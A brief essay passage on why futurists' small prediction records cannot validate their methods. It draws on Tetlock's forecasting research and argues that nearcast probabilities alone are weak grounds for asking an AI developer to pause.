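A small record of predictions may not show whether a method works. Suppose a method's yes-or-no predictions are right 60 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Over 20 predictions, it has about a 24 percent chance of getting ten or fewer right and looking no better than guessing. Few futurists have left even 20 predictions clear enough to score.

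His argument is weaker against Tetlock's research, which covered many experts and almost 20 years. Those experts gave the numerical probabilities that Karnofsky found missing from past futurism, and they still forecast less accurately than simple rules, so using numbers isn't enough. People who try to be reasonable about a neglected question sometimes succeed, but we mostly remember the ones who did, so we would also need to count the failures to know how well this approach works.

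An inconclusive record doesn't justify confidence in these methods either. It's reasonable to use nearcasts and scenarios to find neglected problems when nobody has shown that they fail. But asking a developer to give up six months because of a probability from one would require some evidence that such probabilities are better than simply extending the trend.
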